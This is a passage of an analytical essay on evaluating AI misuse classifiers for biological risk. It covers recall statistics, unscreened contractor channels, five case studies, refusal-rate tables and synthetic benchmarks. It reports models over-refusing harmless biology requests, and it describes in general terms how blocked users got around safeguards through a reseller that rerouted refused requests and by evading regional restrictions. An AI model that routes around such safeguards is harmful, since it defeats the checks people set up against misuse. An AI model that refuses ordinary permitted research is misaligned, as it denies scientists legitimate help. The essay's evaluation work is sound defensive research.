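When harm is very rare, the first term almost vanishes and *F* is nearly equal to *f*. Suppose *f* is 0.05% and one conversation in a million is harmful. A classifier that catches every harmful conversation would flag 0.0501% of traffic, and one that catches none would flag 0.0500%. The refusal rate is therefore good evidence about false alarms, but it would barely change if the classifier stopped catching real misuse.

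### Why misses stay unseen

To calculate recall, a company needs to know how many harmful conversations its classifier missed, but reviewers mostly read the conversations it flagged. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. It occurs when doctors order a definitive examination mainly for patients who screen positive, so they confirm the cases the test caught but never learn about most of those it missed.

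Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches half of them and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Reviewers read all of the roughly 550 flagged conversations and confirm that 50 are harmful. They also read 1,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. Only 50 of the roughly 999,450 unflagged conversations are harmful, so the reviewers have about a 95% chance of finding none. If they find none and calculate recall from the conversations they have read, they get 50 out of 50, or 100%.

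As calculated earlier, finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.3%, or about 3,000 in a million, so the classifier's recall could be anywhere from 1.6% to 100%.

The number of unflagged conversations that reviewers must read, on average, to find one miss is approximately

1/(*π*(1 − *r*)).

| Prevalence of harmful conversations | If recall is 80% | If recall is 95% |
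|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 million | 20 million |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, reviewers would have to read about three times as many conversations as it takes to find one on average. A better classifier takes more reading to verify because its misses are rarer. At five minutes per conversation, 200,000 conversations would occupy one full-time reviewer for about nine years.

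Finding a single miss would also leave recall uncertain. Suppose the classifier catches 95 harmful conversations per million, and reviewers find one miss among 200,000 unflagged conversations. The 95% interval for the number of misses per million runs from about 0.1 to 28, so recall could be as low as 77% or as high as 99.9%.

Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the most suspicious unflagged conversations, as described earlier, but they cannot read every conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on the misuse its investigators found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes users who reached Claude through services that do not retain conversations. A random sample of stored conversations would leave out those users, who may have the most to hide.

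The alternative is to look for harmful conversations without relying on the classifier. If investigators find 40 cases through tips or account records, and the classifier had flagged 30 of them, its estimated recall is 75%. This works only if the cases investigators find are as easy to classify as other harmful conversations. Obvious offenders are probably easier for both investigators and the classifier to find, which would make the estimate too high.

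A company can also test its screening by planting known cases. OpenAI did something close to this when it ran two days of its testers' traffic through the pipeline that identifies accounts for banning. OpenAI reports that every tester active on those days was queued for human review. That is encouraging, but even if all 16 testers were active, the result would only support an account-level recall of at least about 79%. The testers were also trying hard to obtain forbidden material in a short time, which would leave more signs than asking one careful question a week.

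### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A classifier also misses harmful conversations in channels it does not screen. If a share *c* of harmful conversations passes through screened channels, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those, it catches *cr* of the total. With 80% coverage and 95% recall, that is 76%. A benchmark measures *r* and gives no information about *c*.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the gap, which lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting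 meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have caught.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic thought many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kinds of attacker, and that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period. According to Constantin, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

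- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which people attacked the model on purpose.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Sonnet 5 flagged only 62 transcripts from 133 million exchanges, which is some reassurance that large-scale misuse did not take place. But its recall on these conversations is unknown. It also searched what people wrote rather than what they received, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. If biologists read 1,000 of the unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share would still be 0.3%, or about 400,000 exchanges.

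The attack exercises offer a better check because their organisers presumably have records, independent of any classifier, of who was told to seek harmful biological help. Anthropic could count how many of the assigned attempts Sonnet 5 flagged, then run the blocking classifier on the same transcripts. Recall on assigned attacks may differ from recall on covert misuse, but it would show whether 62 is likely to be nearly the full total or a small fraction of it.

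### Five cases in which intent stayed uncertain

Anthropic's September report describes five investigations of biological work, and is the most detailed public account of what a company finds when it looks beyond single conversations. Anthropic withholds the researchers' names and countries and says it does not claim they intended harm.

| Case | Category of work | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
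| 1 | Grant application for research to enhance a virus | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Planning and analysis for research on a virus with pandemic potential | Did not stop the work, which took place on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity, with the aim of weakening them | Let the requests through |
| 4 | Atlas of venom toxins and software to design new ones, with therapeutic aims | Let most of the work through, by design |
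| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of the work through, by design |

Investigators had much more evidence than a labeller who reads one transcript, because they could examine weeks of messages, account records, network traffic and institutional links. In the first case, the application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the biological agents vague in official progress reports.

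Each of these reasons for concern has an innocent explanation. The users in all five cases evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, but anyone in an excluded country has to do that to use Claude for any purpose. A researcher may also keep a progress report vague to protect unpublished work. Anthropic adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research, as in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where thousands believed their weapons work was basic or defensive science. In such a case, a label based on the user's truthful answer would still be wrong.

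Anthropic banned the accounts in the fourth and fifth cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so the outcome of an investigation can't serve as a misuse label either. If a developer used conversations from banned accounts as the harmful half of a test set, the test would not measure recall on confirmed misuse.

The classifier's performance depends on which projects the policy counts as harmful. If all five count, it stopped one. But Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and the company says that allowing the toxin work was consistent with that purpose. By that standard, the third, fourth and fifth cases are not misses. Recall can't be estimated from these cases under either standard, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and noticed the first because the classifier had blocked it.

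The second case is a problem of coverage. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on models that Anthropic considered too weak to need its strictest safeguards. Anthropic believes that the classifiers on its stronger models kept the researcher away from them, and that the researcher got only limited, largely clerical help. Recall would not measure this benefit of screening, because a test on the stronger models would leave the researcher out, and a test on all traffic would count all the researcher's conversations as misses.

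In the first case, by contrast, a successful block did not end the work. The researchers were customers of a reseller whose platform redirected requests to another company's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with write-ups of the same research. A benchmark would score the original block as a complete success.

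The third case raises doubts about measuring by either account or message. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft the grant application. Labeling the whole account would also label the other customers' work, and labeling one message would miss the project.

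Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because Anthropic selected this traffic by institution, the count can't be used to estimate prevalence among other users. It suggests, though, that conversations of uncertain status are much more common in real traffic than openly malicious ones. A synthetic corpus made of clear requests for weapons and clear requests for homework help would leave out these uncertain conversations.

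### False alarms and blocked research

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users can coexist with a much higher rate for biology, because most users never ask about it. If 1% of traffic concerned biology and all the false alarms fell there, the false-positive rate for biology would be 5%. If they all fell on advanced laboratory work that made up 0.1% of traffic, the rate for that work would be 50%. These traffic shares are invented, but a company could publish the real rate for biology conversations alongside the overall one, and a working scientist would learn far more from it.

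OpenAI and its later Astra card do give figures for biology, although they describe refusals by the model rather than blocks by the monitor:

| Type of request | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use, handled safely | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

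GPT-5.4 refused about three in ten of the harmless biology requests in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in a hundred, but it also handled severe and dual-use requests safely a little less often than GPT-5.4. Astra improved on GPT-5.4 in all three rows of the table, so a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without giving more unsafe answers. The monitor can still block a harmless request after the model has agreed to answer it, and the table does not count those cases.

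ChatGPT agent's human testers also found that the system had been unnecessarily cautious about harmless biology in 25 of the 69 submissions they considered safe. The testers were looking for dangerous answers, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often scientists meet such refusals.

Even an accurate false-positive rate leaves out much of the legitimate work that screening blocks. If a policy forbids giving the general public detailed help with dual-use experiments, blocking a vaccine researcher's request for that help counts as a correct detection. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions. Broadening such a policy can block more legitimate research without changing the measured false-positive rate, because the newly blocked requests count as harmful.

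Both companies are starting to vet users to deal with this. OpenAI now runs the programme for vetted institutions that it was still building in 2025. Anthropic concludes from its five cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. To test screening in such a programme, a developer would need a corpus that records each user's access rights as well as the conversation text.

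## What a synthetic benchmark can support before deployment

Before release, a developer has no live traffic, so a synthetic corpus may be most of the available evidence. Whether the corpus is enough depends on what the developer wants to claim. The table lists six claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Are unreviewed labels enough? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The test runs and gives the same result twice | Yes | Fixed versions of the corpus and classifier |
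| A later version has not lost ground on the same conversations | Only to show that verdicts changed | Expert reading of the conversations whose verdicts changed |
| The classifier misses a certain kind of conversation | No | One example that an expert confirms |
| Classifier A beats B on this corpus at the same false-positive rate | No | Reviewed labels where A and B differ, and on the harmless conversations that set the thresholds |
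| Recall on a defined class of conversation is at least *x* | No | Reviewed labels on enough independent examples |
| Recall in use is at least *x* | No | Reviewed labels and evidence about real traffic |

### What each claim takes

A developer can measure repeatability without labels by comparing the verdicts from two identical runs. If 10 verdicts in 1,000 change between identical runs, a difference of 10 verdicts between two versions of the classifier means little.

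Suppose an old version flags 900 of 1,000 conversations labelled harmful. A new version flags 910, having added 30 and dropped 20. A biologist reads these 50 conversations and finds that 12 of the 30 added and 18 of the 20 dropped are actually harmful. The new version therefore catches six fewer harmful conversations, although its reported recall rose from 90% to 91%. This can happen even if 98% of the "harmful" labels are right.

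The biologist can ignore the other 950 conversations because both versions give the same verdict on each, so they count equally for both versions whatever their true labels. Reviewing only the disagreements between a classifier and the labels biases the measured recall, as explained earlier, but reviewing all the disagreements between two classifiers shows which one catches more. The developer should include conversations labelled harmless if the two versions disagree on them.

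One confirmed example is enough to show that a classifier can miss a certain kind of conversation, even if the corpus is unrepresentative and most of its labels are wrong. If half of the classifier's apparent misses are mislabelled, an expert who reads seven chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one real miss. The example does not show how often such misses happen, and failing to find one does not rule them out.

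Comparing two classifiers at the same false-positive rate requires reviewed labels for both the harmful and the harmless conversations in the corpus. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and 10,000 conversations are labelled harmless, so each classifier may flag at most ten of them. If 20 of the 10,000 are actually harmful, a good classifier will give those 20 high scores. The developer then has to raise its threshold until at least ten of them go unflagged, which also lowers its recall on the rest of the corpus. A worse classifier that doesn't recognise the 20 can keep a lower threshold. The stricter the limit, the fewer wrong labels it takes to distort the comparison this way.

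To claim a minimum recall on a defined class, a developer needs a lower confidence bound. If a classifier catches all of 59 independent, confirmed examples, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on that class is at least 95%. The same claim requires 93 examples if the classifier misses one, and 124 if it misses two. Claiming at least 99% recall with the same confidence requires 299 examples with no misses. Near-copies of one scenario don't count as independent examples.

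The class can be narrow, such as "conversations that this generator writes to this instruction and that reviewers confirm as harmful". Nobody then has to search the "harmless" conversations for harmful ones, because those are outside the class. But the measured recall also applies only to that class. If 60% of real harmful conversations belong to it, for example, 95% recall on the class guarantees only 57% overall. Nobody knows the real share before release, and it can fall afterwards as people learn what the classifier catches.

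### Agreement instead of recall

Makers of medical tests often have to report results without knowing for certain which patients are ill. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" (the medical name for recall) and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. A reference standard is the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. A maker who compares a new test with anything else does the same arithmetic but calls the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

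By this rule, recall measured on constructed labels is positive percent agreement with the generator's instructions. For example, BioGuard's 28.9% recall on Tang's test is its positive percent agreement.

The rate of agreement between a test and a set of labels depends on which one is used as the denominator. BioGuard flagged 28.9% of the conversations labelled harmful, but 100% of the conversations it flagged had that label. The FDA therefore tells test makers to state which calculation they did. It also warns that "agreement is not a measure of 'correctness'", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. When agreement is poor, the new test may be worse or better than the comparator, and no statistical method can determine which from the agreement figures.

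The medical comparison makes constructed labels look better than they are. Even a poor comparator in medicine is at least based on a specimen from the patient, but a constructed label is assigned before the conversation is written, so it cannot depend on anything in the text.

The FDA also describes how to measure accuracy instead of agreement. An expert panel can define a new reference standard, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects specimens. For misuse screening, the blind expert review described earlier would serve as that standard, even if it covers only a properly weighted sample. After that review, a developer can reasonably report estimated recall.

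Some classifiers refer uncertain conversations to a person instead of flagging or passing them. For a medical test with unclear results, the guidance suggests reporting two sets of figures, one counting those results as positive and the other counting them as negative. CASCADE's two false-positive rates, given earlier, are an example. Leaving out the referrals would probably bias the figures, because they are likely to be the hard cases.

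### Where a benchmark fits in the case for release

Recall is only part of what a developer has to show before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
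5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Tests on fixed datasets are one kind of evidence in the third step, alongside attacks by people and by automated tools. UK AISI recommends that third parties gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

The result can take the form of a *safety case*, an engineering term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which begins "A structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". A safety case must show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so a score is not a safety case without an argument that connects it to that use.

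Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of harmful requests. Hired attackers then try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how long they take. A model of risk converts that time into expected harm:

risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year to cause large-scale harm, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by making each stage take longer. If someone gets *Q* useful answers a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for *r* answers takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

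*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them.

Suppose a person needs 60 answers and gets two a day, so the work takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 45 days, reaching the same chance of success takes 75 days. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that people who would have spent 30 days would not spend 75.

Recall on a fixed corpus does not appear in these formulas. An attacker might need an hour or several months to evade a classifier with 95% recall, depending on how easy its misses are to find. A high score on a synthetic benchmark therefore cannot replace the attack exercise.

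The attack exercise also depends on constructed requests. The safety case needs these to be representative of what misusers would ask for, and the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list for this is "expert assessment". They advise matching the share of requests at each stage of an attack to what a malicious user would send, with help from experts and from studies of how much AI helps novices. They also advise hiding the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that it cannot tune the safeguards to them. Unrealistic wording matters less here than in a fixed corpus because the attackers can reword requests freely, but a missing category of request would still go untested.

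A synthetic corpus has a more modest use in this scheme, which is checking each update. The hypothetical developer updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses, and attackers cannot repeat weeks of work each time. The developer can run a fixed corpus after every update, and experts can read the conversations whose verdicts changed.

Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. Their method suits slow routes to harm better than fast ones, since the developer needs time to notice a problem and respond.

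American guidance is less specific to misuse. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark for a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such tests cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short. For misuse labels, a shortage of expertise is a reason for caution, because wrong labels are then likely to go uncorrected.

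A related report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the uncertainty of benchmark scores. It applies generalised linear mixed models, statistical models that can separate the difficulty of individual questions from the ability of the systems, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST says these models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. However, a better model of sampling error does not detect wrong labels, and it could treat a mislabelled conversation as a difficult one because good classifiers would keep being marked wrong on it.

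GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work. It recommends shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. With a shared benchmark, everyone would test on the same conversations, but the labels would still need review.

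### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model may pass a test of 1,000 queries and still fail once it answers millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a query they almost always refuse may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Measuring it gives information about the risk of failure even when every answer in the test was safe.

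Small probabilities add up over many queries. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, that chance is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The riskiest queries matter most, and a larger deployment will include riskier ones than the test did. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

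In practice, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by a constant factor, where *p* is the probability for the riskiest query. Suppose *p* is typically 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. Then −log₁₀ *p* falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives a probability of about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

To test the method, the researchers had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

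The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor in the thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors averaged below 0.02, but the forecasts could still badly mislead a developer who cares about one failure in a billion queries.

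Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. But a useless answer can also contain the keyword, so this test has the same labelling problem as any other unreviewed corpus.

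The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release to meet this assumption, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Their queries were synthetic and did not adapt. A forecast from a synthetic corpus therefore predicts what would happen if the same generator wrote many more queries. A developer could extend the method to a chatbot with a classifier by measuring how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer and the classifier fails to block it, but this would require the same assumption.

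### Is an imperfect benchmark better than none?

Imperfect benchmarks have already exposed failures, which is an argument for publishing them. LatchBio's comparison had only 73 tasks and disputable labels, yet it gave good reason to doubt that six open classifiers could handle that kind of work. A public test also lets outsiders inspect the conversations. Relying on private tests may be worse, because outsiders know very little about the quality of most evaluations that companies don't describe publicly, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

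The same review also finds that scores on all the publicly described benchmarks quickly reached their ceilings, with uncertain implications for real risk. Those benchmarks test what models can do rather than how well classifiers work, but a perfect score on a synthetic corpus would be similarly hard to interpret. Publishing a benchmark can make its scores even harder to interpret. Scale AI, which recently released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with NIST's AI centre, argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company therefore stresses that its data are held out.

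Requiring a precise recall figure on unchecked labels can also make the classifier worse. Suppose a company requires 95% reported recall for release, and 10% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. By the earlier formula, a perfect classifier scores 90% and fails, and any classifier that passes must flag at least half of the mislabelled harmless conversations. Engineers who tune a classifier to meet the target will therefore train it to block legitimate users.

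The arguments for publishing mostly support releasing the conversations and the misses, because outsiders can check a miss by reading it. They give little support for publishing a headline recall figure, which outsiders can't check without reviewing a large sample. Developers can also often avoid choosing between an unreviewed figure and no figure. If 80% of the "harmful" labels are right, a biologist would have to read about 74 conversations to confirm 59 harmful ones. At five minutes each, that takes about six hours, and if the classifier flags all 59, the developer can claim at least 95% recall on that class. Advanced technical conversations take longer to read, and a second reviewer doubles the work, but it is still much less work than building the classifier.

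### What a report should state

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with STREAM. Each report included useful details that the others left out, which suggests companies could disclose more than they do.

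For a misuse classifier tested on a synthetic corpus, a reader needs at least these items:

- **Policy:** the written rules that define "harmful", including how they treat borderline cases and users with special access.
- **Generator:** the model and version that wrote the conversations, its instructions, and the number of independent scenarios behind them.
- **Labeller:** who or what assigned the labels, with what expertise, and whether they saw the generator's instruction or the classifier's verdict.
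- **Review rate:** how many conversations qualified people checked in each combination of label and verdict, and how they chose them. If nobody checked any, the report should call its result agreement.
- **Agreement:** how often reviewers agreed with each other before discussion, and how often they agreed with the constructed labels, given separately for harmful and harmless ones.
- **Class counts:** the number of harmful and harmless conversations before and after review, and the number that the developer discarded.
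- **Threshold:** its value, the data the developer used to set it, and the false-positive rate there.
- **Intervals:** a 95% interval for every rate, calculated from independent scenarios, next to the fraction itself (80/277 as well as 28.9%).
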